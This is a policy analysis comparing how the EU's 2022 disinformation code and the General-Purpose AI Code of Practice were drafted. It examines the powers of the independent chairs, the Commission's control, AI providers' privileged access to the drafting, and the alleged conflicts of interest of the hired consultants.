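In Commitment 1 of the current text, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, for example, signatories involved in placing advertising promise to "defund the dissemination of disinformation". Measure 1.1 requires those that sell advertising to adopt, publish and enforce policies that keep ads away from disinformation. For the qualitative element, signatories describe these policies and link to them. For the service-level indicator, they count the actions they took to enforce each policy, by member state or language.

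Google's report for the first year of the 2018 code includes a roughly similar figure. Between September 2018 and August 2019, Google took 314,288 actions against EU-based advertising accounts for breaking its policy on misrepresentation. The 2022 indicator would require Google to break such a total down by country, a real improvement because it could reveal a country where Google hardly enforced the policy. But the count could still rise either because Google had become stricter or because more dishonest advertisers had turned up. Such policies also catch ordinary commercial deception, so the count would be a poor measure of action against disinformation in particular.

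An estimate of how much advertising money still reaches disinformation sites would be more useful. VVA proposed such an indicator in its 2020 study, based on the revenue of the 100 leading sites that spread disinformation. Measure 1.1 does not include one. Signatories agreed only to set up a working group to develop a method for reporting data on such advertising and recommend an additional indicator within six months.

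Signatories had six months to carry out their commitments and another month to report. The largest platforms then report every six months and the other signatories once a year. The permanent task force, which the Commission chairs, reviews the code and can adapt the commitments. Its members are the signatories, media regulators, the European Digital Media Observatory and the EU's diplomatic service.

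### Choosing from the menu

Signatories choose which of the code's 44 commitments to take on. Each lists in a subscription document the commitments and measures that are "relevant and pertinent" to its services and explains why it left out the others. Under the current preamble, a signatory can also drop a commitment later without the task force's approval, as long as it discusses the change with the task force and gives its reasons. Several large platforms have since used this option to reduce their commitments.

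A code for such different organisations has to leave them some choice. A fact-checker has no advertising system to police, and a small video site can't do everything that YouTube can. Smaller signatories may therefore adapt measures to their size, and trade associations take on no obligations on behalf of their members. Signatories could also choose among commitments in the first code. Twitter turned down two of the 15, on helping users to judge doubtful news and on giving authoritative information priority in automated rankings.

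Each firm decides for itself which commitments are relevant, and this is the code's weak point. EU DisinfoLab warned that this would leave "gaping holes" and suggested that the task force as a whole might assign commitments. The European Commission left the decision with the signatories. It did not endorse the 2022 code, although it considered that the text as a whole met the expectations in its guidance.

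### Did more drafters produce a more demanding text?

The 2022 code is plainly more demanding than the first, but it is less clear that the additional drafters were responsible. Ten of them, including fact-checkers, campaigners and anti-disinformation companies, gave their view of the code in Avaaz's *EU Disinformation Code* (2022). The table compares what the Commission had asked for with what the drafters agreed.

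| The Commission's request in 2021 | Result in the 2022 code |
|---|---|
| Indicators by member state | Included, though many are loosely worded |
| Permanent task force | Included |
| Public website for reports | Included |
| Indicators of how much disinformation circulates overall | Signatories to agree on a method within six months |
| Warnings to users who had interacted with false content | Most major platforms agreed only to test them |
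| Information for users on how trustworthy a news source is | Almost all large platforms refused |

The drafters accepted new forms of reporting and supervision much more readily than changes to what users see. The items they accepted were already in the Commission's guidance months before the 26 newcomers joined. The idea of separate indicators for each service and for disinformation as a whole came even earlier, from VVA's study. Most of the visible improvement therefore seems to come from the Commission and its evaluators.

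The newcomers may still have stopped the platforms from weakening the guidance. Sam Jeffers of Who Targets Me, a group that tracks political advertising, said civil society's expertise had made the code stronger. This is plausible but hard to check because the talks were confidential. One dispute, however, shows the limits of the newcomers' influence. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, took part in the drafting and wanted platforms to show users information about how reliable sources are. It had an obvious business interest in the idea, but the Commission's guidance also supported it. According to NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, every large platform except Microsoft refused.

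ACT thought the code demanded far too little of the platforms. Its complaint that promising to "quantitatively report" does not create a meaningful indicator fits Measure 1.1 rather well. But it went too far in claiming that the code offered "little to no" effective indicators, because the first code had not required even a crude count by country. DOT Europe (2022), the platforms' trade association, called the measures "extensive and ambitious" in a statement by Siada El Ramly, who had also defended the 2018 text.

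The number of commitments, 44 against 15, exaggerates the difference between the codes. A platform that can leave a strict commitment out of its subscription document has less reason to fight it during the drafting. This freedom probably helped the drafters agree on a stronger text, since Microsoft could accept the commitment on trustworthy sources without Meta or Google having to follow. As a result, the published code is stricter than what any one platform promised.

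## How was the AI code drafted, and what could its independent chairs decide?

The AI Office had 13 outside experts draft the AI code as chairs and vice-chairs. They produced three public drafts and a final version while taking comments from more than a thousand participants. They could adopt a rule that most participants opposed, but they had to clear each draft with the Commission before publishing it, and other bodies decided whether the finished text would have any legal effect.

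### Eleven months and four rounds of comment

On 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force, the AI Office invited organisations to help draw up the code. Companies qualified if they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups had to be present there and have a legitimate interest. Academics needed relevant expertise but could live anywhere. The AI Office also opened a public consultation, using questions it had written, and received 427 responses.

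Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September. The AI Office had set up four working groups, and participants could join as many as they liked. One covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how providers should manage it internally.

The consultation was the first round of feedback, followed by a round on each of the three drafts. The chairs announced the deadlines for written comments in their opening statements, starting with the one in the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

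| Draft | Published | Written comments due | Time until the next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 3 weeks |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 8 weeks |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | More than 14 weeks |

The last column shows the time from each comment deadline to the next version. For the first draft, it was only three weeks. The chairs received 354 written submissions on that draft, according to the European Commission, and also met the working groups, where participants could speak, ask questions and answer polls. The second draft was 66 pages long, up from 36. In the opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs acknowledged the "short timeframe" and said they had concentrated on clarifying the text, adding essential details and refining their approach.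 It was therefore a bad time to ask them to rethink a basic choice, although outsiders could not have seen those choices before the first draft.

Speaking in a meeting was harder than commenting in writing. Each working group had about 300 people, of whom ten preselected participants could speak at a meeting, according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*. The article also criticises the timetable for favouring large organisations with staff to spare. The chairs made some effort to help the others by setting up a website for the third draft with the text, two sets of frequently asked questions and an explainer, which they recommended even to people who had not read the earlier drafts (the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)).

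The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July. MediaLaws attributes the delay to criticism of the third draft, after which drafting paused and the chairs consulted providers. *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, a Goethe University article about a professor there who was one of the chairs, mainly blames the "intensive coordination" the drafters needed with the AI Office and other Commission departments, including the one for copyright. Both explanations are probably right, since heavy criticism would have given the chairs and the Commission more to settle between them.

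According to a closing message to participants, which the picture agencies' association CEPIC reproduced, the drafting involved more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and over 1,600 responses to the three drafts. The Commission's press release mentions only "over 1,000 stakeholders". These figures don't show how much of the input the chairs used.

### Who the chairs were

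The AI Office chose the chairs from experts who had applied. Its criteria were expertise, independence, geographical diversity and gender balance, according to a Commission announcement reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). The table gives the chairs' fields and affiliations when they were appointed.

| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, human-centric AI, ELLIS Alicante Foundation; Alexander Peukert, copyright law, Goethe University Frankfurt | Rishi Bommasani, societal impact of AI, Stanford; Céline Castets-Renard, technology law, University of Ottawa |
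| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, AI in science and medicine, Medical University of Vienna | Marta Ziosi, AI standards, Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, independent systems designer |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, computer science, Université de Montréal and Mila | Daniel Privitera, AI policy, KIRA Center, Berlin; Nitarshan Rajkumar, AI research, Cambridge |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, technology policy, Stanford | Markus Anderljung, AI regulation, Center for a New American Security; Anka Reuel, technical AI governance, Stanford |

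Bengio was the best known and had won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament. Two of the vice-chairs, Zacherl and Rajkumar, had helped build the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. None of the 13 represented a provider, although Zacherl had once worked at DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory.

MediaLaws reports that some participants objected to the number of chairs from outside the EU, which they saw as a route for foreign influence. Eight of the 13 chairs worked for institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. But the Commission lists ten of the 13 as EU nationals, and it is not obvious that working abroad would make them less loyal to EU law. Before the appointments, Zenner and Kutterer had argued that internationally known experts would make companies outside the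 EU more willing to accept the code.

The mix of professions mattered more in practice. Only Peukert and Castets-Renard, who were in charge of copyright, were lawyers. The others came mostly from computer science and AI governance. That background suited a text about testing models, but they also had to interpret a statute, and for that they relied on legal advice from the AI Office.

The chairs worked unpaid, but the Commission hired consultancies to support the drafting. In June 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that the consultancies had conflicts of interest (Euronews (2025)).

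### The power to write

The chairs turned out to have a larger role than the European Commission's call of July 2024 suggested. The call described their job as "synthesising submissions" from the consultation and the participants, which sounds like secretarial work. Zenner and Kutterer more accurately called the future chairs "de facto pen holders" at the time.

Peukert has since analysed the process as a legal scholar. He knows it firsthand but is not neutral, since he co-wrote the copyright chapter and held power in the arrangement he is assessing. By his account, the chairs moderated the discussions, drew together the comments, and wrote all three drafts and the final version. They presented the drafts in their own name, and their names are on the front pages of the final chapters.

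The chairs of the AI code did not need anyone's consent to a particular rule. Working groups in the European standards bodies also have a leader who prepares drafts, but that leader has to bring the members to a consensus. Peukert writes that the chairs were in principle free to adopt rules that some or even most stakeholders rejected, and that they did so.

Article 56 of the AI Act lists independent experts among the "other relevant stakeholders" who may support the drafting of a code, and a recital provides for the AI Office to consult experts, but neither mentions experts writing the code. The chairs' power came from how the AI Office chose to organise the work, so the Office could organise the next revision differently without any change to the Act.

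It's difficult to find out how the chairs used this freedom when comments conflicted, because their public statements are mostly about aims. With the third draft, for example, they stressed the need to balance clear commitments against the flexibility to adapt as the technology changes (European Commission). A publisher and an AI company could both agree with that aim and still want opposite things from the copyright chapter.

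In March 2025, a group of current and former lawmakers who had worked on the AI Act complained that the third draft treated the assessment of some risks, including risks to democracy, as voluntary. According to Meyer (2025), in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, Schaake noted their suggestions for the wording and said the chairs looked forward to "engaging with all stakeholders further". She did not say whether she agreed with the lawmakers.

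The chairs may not have been free to say much more. Each had signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030, five years after publication, unless the AI Office agrees in writing. Some secrecy may be justified while a text is under negotiation, because drafters need to be able to try out an idea and drop it. Five years of it is harder to justify, since the AI Office has to review the code at least every two years. Whoever revises the code will want to know why the first drafters rejected an alternative, and so will the people who proposed it.

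Soon after the code was published, Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) proposed, as a partial remedy, that the AI Office work with the chairs on a public report about the difficulties they had met, such as deciding which meetings to open to the public and how to deal with lobbying by powerful companies. The commentary is generally favourable and calls the process transparent and inclusive. Participants could read every draft, unlike outsiders to the 2022 disinformation code. But they could not see what happened between drafts, when the chairs made their decisions.

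### What the Commission kept in its own hands

The AI Office selected the chairs, ran the meetings, set the timetable and published the drafts. The AI Act lists the public summary of training data among the issues a code should cover, but the AI Office decided to write the template for this summary itself rather than leave it to the chairs. It showed participants its preliminary ideas once and took written comments on them. The template has more force than the chairs' text because every provider has to fill it in, including those that refuse to sign the code.

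The definition of systemic risk was less clear-cut. In a box it inserted in the chairs' second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines the term and suggested that the chairs' thoughts on it might fit better in the Office's own guidelines.

Most of the Commission's influence was less visible. According to Goethe University's article, no draft became public until it had been coordinated with the Commission's hierarchy, which sometimes gave detailed feedback, and the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated". The article is about Peukert and presumably relies on him, so it does not independently confirm his account. Still, a chair has little reason to exaggerate other people's influence on his work.

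The chairs had some independence, however. Peukert notes that the AI Office and the Commission did not always welcome what the chairs wrote. The chairs also had some leverage, because the Commission wanted to present the code as the work of independent experts. That would have been much harder if Bengio or Schaake had publicly resigned over an instruction from the Commission.

The way the AI Office divided the work also limited the chairs. The office had planned to appoint one chair to coordinate the four groups and keep the drafts consistent, but it never did. The groups also did not match the law very well. One group handled both transparency and copyright, which are separate duties with different exemptions for open-source models, while the other three split the single set of duties on systemic risk.

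The chairs corrected some of this during drafting. By the first draft they had separated the measures for all providers from those on systemic risk, and by the third they had split the code into separate documents on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Different people wrote these documents, and the styles differed. Two law professors wrote the copyright document in dense legal language. The transparency document contained a form for providers to fill in, and the safety document ran to 61 pages, with drawings and a glossary.

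The Commission published the final version as three "separately authored chapters". As a result, a provider could sign one chapter without the others, which nobody seems to have planned. Article 56 of the AI Act lets a provider whose models pose no systemic risk limit itself to the duties that apply to all providers, but it has no equivalent rule for a provider that wants only the safety chapter. Yet xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only that chapter, and the Commission accepted the signature. Peukert concludes that there are in effect three codes. A coordinating chair might have produced a more unified text that was harder to sign in parts, although the Commission would still have had to decide whether to accept a partial signature.

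### The chairs and the hired facilitator

The chairs of the AI code could listen to a provider's objection and still leave the text unchanged. Oreste Pollicino, the honest broker of the 2022 disinformation code, was in nearly the opposite position, since he could suggest a compromise but not impose one.

The chairs' wording also mattered more because the AI code, unlike the disinformation code, has no menu of commitments. A provider that dislikes one measure has to accept it or give up the whole chapter. This gave the chairs more influence over what providers committed to, but it also meant that a single unacceptable measure could lose a provider's signature on the rest of the chapter. Signatories who draft their own code know roughly what they will sign, whereas the chairs had to work it out from comments, workshops and private meetings, in which providers had an incentive to sound less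 willing than they were.

Peukert knows of no other non-legislative EU instrument whose drafting was entrusted to independent experts in this way. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, think this approach could be a more accessible and legitimate alternative to the standards bodies, where public input is limited and fees can keep small organisations out. They also warn of tokenism, which is inviting a wide range of people for the sake of appearances. According to MediaLaws, this is more or less what happened, because hundreds of people joined working groups that did no writing.

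Meeting that criticism would have been difficult, because three hundred people can't write a chapter together. If they had tried, the organisations with the most lawyers would probably have done best. A more reasonable demand is that drafters explain how they handled the main objections. Unlike a standards body that works by consensus, the chairs did not have to deal with sustained opposition before finishing, so participants depended more on their explanations.

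The drafters of the two codes also depended on different people. The disinformation code's facilitator had the platforms as clients. The AI code's chairs were independent of the providers but less so of the Commission, which had picked them, advised them on the law and cleared their drafts. For a code that interprets a statute, depending on the regulator is better than depending on the firms, since the regulator at least answers to the public.

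### Did the final text respect everyone's red lines?

Peukert argues that the published code already reflected "the positions and red lines of all key actors". Within about three weeks of publication, 26 companies had signed it and the AI Office and the AI Board had found it adequate. In his view, this could not have happened so quickly if any of these actors had still had a fundamental objection.

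He must be right about the Commission, because it had cleared every draft. The claim is also plausible for the providers that signed, among them Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act and signed the lawmakers' letter in March, said that providers had won "important concessions" and that members of the Parliament had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright (IAPP).

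But "all key actors" is too strong. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricts innovation, and xAI rejected two of the three chapters (Euronews (2025)). Meta develops some of the best-known general-purpose models, so it can hardly be a minor actor. Counting only signatories as key actors would make the claim true of any signed code.

The speed is also weaker evidence than it looks. A firm that wanted to rely on the code from the day its duties began had to decide within those three weeks, whether or not it liked the text. The Commission was in a hurry too. A contributor to a Tech Policy Press discussion pointed out that it was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and that signatures from AI companies were the best way to do so. Some firms may have signed a text they disliked because the alternative was more scrutiny, which would mean that the code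 stayed within their red lines only because the prospect of scrutiny had changed what they would accept.

It is not clear that the member states had expressed any red lines. The AI Board and its group on general-purpose models were not in place until the end of 2024, after drafting had begun, and Peukert himself describes the Board's role as largely that of an adviser or observer. Rights-holders and civil society groups did have red lines, but they could neither sign the code nor withhold approval, so the speed of signing and approval does not show whether the chairs respected those red lines.

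A narrower version of his claim holds. By July 2025 the chairs and the Commission had a text that most large providers would rather sign than refuse. The chairs could still have adopted rules that most stakeholders rejected, as he also claims, because people often object to a rule in a consultation and then tolerate it.

### Who answers for the text?

Peukert also concludes that responsibility for the code is diffuse. The chairs drafted it, the providers signed it, and the AI Office and the AI Board approved it. There was no formal vote, and no actor controlled all three steps.

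In March 2025, the lawmakers sent their complaint about the draft to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, rather than to the chairs who had written it. Benifei and other former negotiators also met AI Office staff, and he came away optimistic that the changes they objected to could still be reversed. Asked whether the Commission would approve the code, a spokesperson said it was reserving its position until the final draft. Schaake, speaking for the chairs, promised further engagement. The people who wrote the draft, those who could veto it and those the lawmakers lobbied were thus not quite the same, and none of them had to defend it as their own decision.

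Responsibility was less evenly spread than "diffuse" suggests. The Commission could not sign the code, but it chose the drafters, cleared their text and then, through the AI Office, helped assess whether that text was adequate. A negative finding would have been a criticism of its own supervision. The AI Board was the only approving body with some distance from the drafting, and it had come late to the subject.

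The European Commission's press release announcing the code, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), says the Commission "received" a text "developed by 13 independent experts". This is accurate, since the chairs did write it, but it omits the Commission's role in drafting it. A critic of a weak measure cannot tell whether the chairs thought it was right, gave in to the Commission or were guessing at what providers would sign. Until the confidentiality period ends in 2030, the Commission is the most sensible place to send the complaint, because it had the power to stop the text at every stage.

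### The second use of the method

The AI Office used the same approach for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, such as deepfakes, which supports separate duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. It began in September 2025 with six independent experts, two working groups and more than 187 participants, and published the code on 10 June 2026 after three rounds of consultation (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). One of the vice-chairs, Giovanni De Gregorio, had helped facilitate the 2022 disinformation code (PPC Land). The drafters separated binding from optional measures more clearly than is usual in such codes, using "will" for what signatories must do and "encouraged" for what they may skip. The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate, and about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, including Google, OpenAI,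 Anthropic and Meta (European Commission (2026)). Meta's signature does not mean it had changed its mind about the AI code, since the new one covers a narrower set of duties. Firms also had a stronger reason to sign, because those that don't must justify their own methods to different national authorities. It is still unclear who wrote the code, since the European Commission describes it on a single web page both as "drawn up by independent experts" and as "drafted by eligible stakeholders".

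## Did AI model providers have more say than other participants?

The AI Office deliberately gave providers more access to the AI code's chairs than other participants had. It invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs, while most other organisations could only submit written comments and attend large online meetings. It is less clear that this was unfair, since only providers can sign the code and only they bear the duties it explains.

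### The April 2025 investigation

Most of the public evidence on access comes from two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl. Corporate Europe Observatory published their findings on 30 April 2025 in *Coded for Privileged Access*, which argues that large technology companies had structural advantages from early on and used them to get a weaker code. The two groups interviewed people involved in the drafting, some anonymously, and obtained confidential papers in which Meta, Google and Microsoft stated their objections.

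This method works fairly well for the open meetings, because several interviewees gave their names and hundreds of other people attended the same meetings and could have contradicted them. It works less well for the provider workshops, since the investigation includes no account of them from a provider or chair. The AI Office and the Commission did not reply to the groups before publication. Corporate Europe Observatory also describes its purpose as exposing and challenging the "privileged access" of corporations, so it was unlikely to conclude that providers had none.

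Some of the witnesses had a stake in the outcome too. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) confirms that two of the council's officers spoke to the investigators. The council represents authors, who were in open dispute with AI companies over the use of their books as training data.

### The provider workshops

Before anyone had applied to take part, the European AI Office announced in its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) that providers would meet the chairs in dedicated workshops in each drafting round, in addition to the meetings open to everyone.

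The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs based that draft on the public consultation and on this workshop. Providers could therefore answer the same written questions as everyone else and then talk to the chairs before there was a draft to comment on. The timetable in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists a fourth round of provider workshops for the week of 24 March 2025.

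Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 US companies, nearly half the total, on a reported list of those invited to the workshops. They were Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The list also included European developers such as Mistral. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops.

Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone had an equal chance to take part and used the same channels. The claim about channels is wrong, because the AI Office's own call describes a channel that only providers could use.

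The Commission had a better answer in Article 56(3) of the AI Act, which lets model providers take part in drawing up a code and gives everyone else, including other companies, only a supporting role. A bank that builds a service on someone else's model therefore has the same standing as a digital-rights group.

Peukert, who co-chaired the copyright work, thinks the Act's wording justified the workshops. He adds that only providers bear the duties and can sign the code, and that they know best how the technology works and what its limits are. He writes that, in any case, the chairs were free to meet any stakeholder who asked. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, told the investigators that the arrangement "could be seen as a compromise". The AI Office had included civil society, which the Act did not require, and had given providers direct access.

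These are good arguments for holding the workshops, since a drafter has to ask the people who run safety tests whether a test is feasible. But they don't justify keeping what providers said there from everyone else, and the AI Office had promised not to do that. In its call, the office mentioned minutes that all participants could read. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) repeated the promise in a weaker form. The workshop would follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and participants would get high-level minutes.

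Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants had not received any minutes, though the Commission seems to have kept some. When a researcher asked it in December 2025 for documents about the drafting, the papers it identified included minutes of about five workshops, but it is not clear which ones.

This seems a more serious failing than the workshops themselves. If a provider told the chairs that a measure was technically impossible, a publisher or an academic who knew otherwise had no chance to answer.

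### How everyone else took part

Most participants dealt with the chairs in online plenaries and working group meetings. They submitted questions beforehand through Slido, a polling tool, and could vote for each other's. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, although sources told the investigators that it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants could not unmute themselves. According to Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19, there was no chat function either, and people could react to a speaker only with emojis. Anyone who wanted a speaking slot had to apply before seeing the document under discussion.

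Each working group had about 300 people, so the AI Office had to ration speaking time. A vote was a defensible way to do this, but it favoured people who could organise, and participants did not know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, the secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of individual participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible allies. Two organisations with the same question could easily split their votes without knowing about each other. Providers had less of this problem because they had already met in their own workshops.

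Everyone had the same deadlines for comments, usually about two weeks, but these were harder to meet for the many civil society organisations that had only one or two people to follow the whole process. The third draft made this worse by arriving nearly a month late and without warning. The European Writers' Council complained privately to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen about a "rushed procedure". The legislature caused part of the rush by allowing only nine months for the whole code in the AI Act, but the AI Office could have told people that the draft would be late.

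Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop. They got one after the third draft, but van der Geest says the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. She concluded that the AI Office saw civil society's input as "secondary at best". Providers, by comparison, had met the chairs before the first draft. The warning about minor changes looks odd in hindsight, since the workshop took place before the end of April and the chairs did not finish until July.

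### Google's complaint that providers were outnumbered

Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders", according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

Google was right on a simple count. The AI Office had approved nearly 400 organisations, and roughly one in ten were providers. But the European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes* puts civil society at only 11% of participants and industry at nearly half. Google could not assume that half would agree with it, because a company that builds products on another firm's model generally wants more documentation from the provider, which may prefer to give less.

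Being outnumbered also mattered less than Google implied in its complaint, because participants never voted on the text. A large majority could submit most of the comments and win the vote on which questions to ask, but it could not outvote Google on any measure.

Some lobbyists also distrusted the drafters. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society". That overstates civil society's role, because the AI Office picked all the chairs and most of them were academics.

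The industry was dissatisfied despite its better access. In *AI Act* (2025), a statement from the day the code came out, the technology trade association CCIA Europe complained that the final text still imposed a "disproportionate burden" on AI providers. This is weak evidence that access achieved little, because a trade association has good reason to say the same about almost any code.

### One chair's meetings

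Outside the official workshops, the chairs could meet people individually. Peukert's university, Goethe University Frankfurt, has published his log of such contacts, the *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. It has 34 entries between November 2024 and June 2025. Six are talks or lectures, and the table sorts the other 28.

| Group | Meetings | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | 9 | OpenAI (twice), Adobe, Alibaba, Amazon, Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Midjourney |
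| Rights-holders | 5 | German press agency dpa (twice), Getty Images, music publishers, scientific publishers |
| Governments | 4 | Germany (twice), Finland, Italy |
| Academics | 4 | European Copyright Society (twice), individual researchers (twice) |
| Trade associations | 2 | AI Chamber, Bitkom |
| Civil society | 1 | Open Future Foundation |
| Think tanks | 1 | Lisbon Council |
| Unknown | 2 | A stored copy of the log lacks the names |

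Peukert met providers almost twice as often as rights-holders, by nine meetings to five. Providers would still lead by nine to seven if both missing names were rights-holders. A few of the labels are debatable. Adobe, for example, develops image models but also sells stock photographs, so it has interests on both sides of the copyright question.

The log supports Peukert's statement that the chairs could meet people other than providers. The press agency dpa discussed the second and third drafts with him, as OpenAI did. He also presented the first draft at an event held by Initiative Urheberrecht, a German alliance of authors' organisations, less than two weeks after it came out. But the log records only one meeting with civil society in eight months.

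It is hard to infer much more from the log because it does not record who asked for a meeting and failed to get one, how long each conversation lasted or whether Peukert changed a sentence because of it. Civil society groups may have had only one meeting because they rarely asked, perhaps for lack of staff, or because they cared more about the safety chapter. The log also leaves out the workshops and plenaries that the Commission hosted, so it understates how much contact Peukert had with providers.

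Peukert was also only one of 13 chairs, and he worked on copyright, where rights-holders have an obvious interest and many lawyers. A chair working on systemic risk would have had little reason to meet music publishers. Providers could have had much more or much less say there, relative to other participants, than they did on copyright.

### Did US companies alone see a late version?

The most serious charge about access is that, in the last weeks of drafting, a small number of leading US companies received bilateral meetings and "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made this charge in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* on 30 June 2025, ten days before the code was published. Paul Nemitz had retired that year as a principal adviser at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati worked on the AI Act at The Future Society, a nonprofit.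 Nemitz was well placed to hear of such access from former colleagues, but the article names no witness or document.

Two sources give some support to the claim about private meetings. WITNESS, a human rights group that followed the drafting, criticised a "closed-doors process conducted with industry" in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*. MediaLaws had already reported that the chairs consulted providers after criticism of the third draft. Neither source mentions companies seeing a text that others could not.

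Peukert's log records that he discussed the "final version" with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland on 25 and 27 June. This partly supports the charge, because a nearly finished text existed and people outside the drafting team were discussing it while most participants had seen nothing since March. But those people were European officials, which partly undermines the charge by making it doubtful that US companies were the only outsiders with access. The log shows no meeting with a named provider about that version, though another chair or the AI Office could still have shown it to companies.

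Regnier denied favouritism on the Commission's behalf two months before Nemitz and Oueslati made their claim, so his denial can't be taken as a response to it. Late private talks with providers therefore seem likely, but it remains unproven that providers had exclusive access to the text.

### The consultants

The AI Office also hired outside help to run the process. The contract went to Wavestone, a French consultancy, together with the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. All three had ties to providers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory:

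- Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working for the AI Office. Wavestone had also worked with Google's cloud business and was a partner of Amazon's.
- The consultancy group Accenture had bought Intellera in April 2024. Accenture described itself as a "key partner" of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others.
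- CEPS counted Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and could contribute to its research priorities.

According to earlier reporting, none of Wavestone's clients were model providers. That could still be true, since a consultancy that installs Copilot may be paid by the companies that use it rather than by Microsoft. Even then, it would have an interest in the success of Microsoft's AI products.

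How much this matters depends on what the consultants did. The AI Office's call had promised the chairs only logistical support. Insiders told the investigators that the consultants managed communications and contacts with participants, and collected questions to prepare for meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for use in the drafting, which is more than logistics. The chairs had only weeks to work through hundreds of submissions, and people that short of time tend to rely on summaries. But nobody has produced evidence that the consultants slanted a summary. The investigators also could not get Wavestone to confirm its tasks.

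EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could affect its impartiality. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the investigators that the Commission has wide discretion here and that ties to companies are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them.

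The two campaign groups were due to file a complaint on 4 June 2025 with the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They told Table.Media (*GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025) that the Commission had still not answered their follow-up questions by then. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules, and that the Commission's tender rules excluded firms with conflicts of interest that might affect their work.

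The groups had a precedent from 2020. The Commission had hired BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, to study how banking supervision should consider environmental and social factors. The previous Ombudsman found that the Commission should have checked more carefully for a conflict of interest, as Agence Europe reported in *Commission should have been "more vigilant" in the 'BlackRock' case*. The case against the AI code's consultants is probably weaker, because BlackRock was to write the study itself, whereas the consultants supported 13 independent drafters.

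No published outcome of the complaint settles the matter. In spring 2026 Anjinho described three ongoing inquiries into AI, and The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* does not list the consultants among their subjects. One of the three concerned possible gaps between a code of practice under the AI Act and the Act itself, for example on reporting energy use.

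That September, Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry, separate from the complaint about the consultants, after Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the bodies that write AI standards. According to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, the objections included that these bodies do not have to disclose who works on the standards and do not publish minutes of their meetings. Participants in the AI code had made much the same complaints. In November 2026 Anjinho asked the Commission to make the work on standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but her request does not cover the code.

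### Why some groups left and others stayed

According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process before the code was finished. The group had warned that deepfakes, propaganda and models that systematically produce inaccurate information threatened the public's right to reliable information.

Other groups had similar doubts but stayed. One representative told the investigators anonymously that by taking part they allowed the organisers to "rubber stamp" the result, but also saw "a real risk that the bare minimums are lowered if we're not there".

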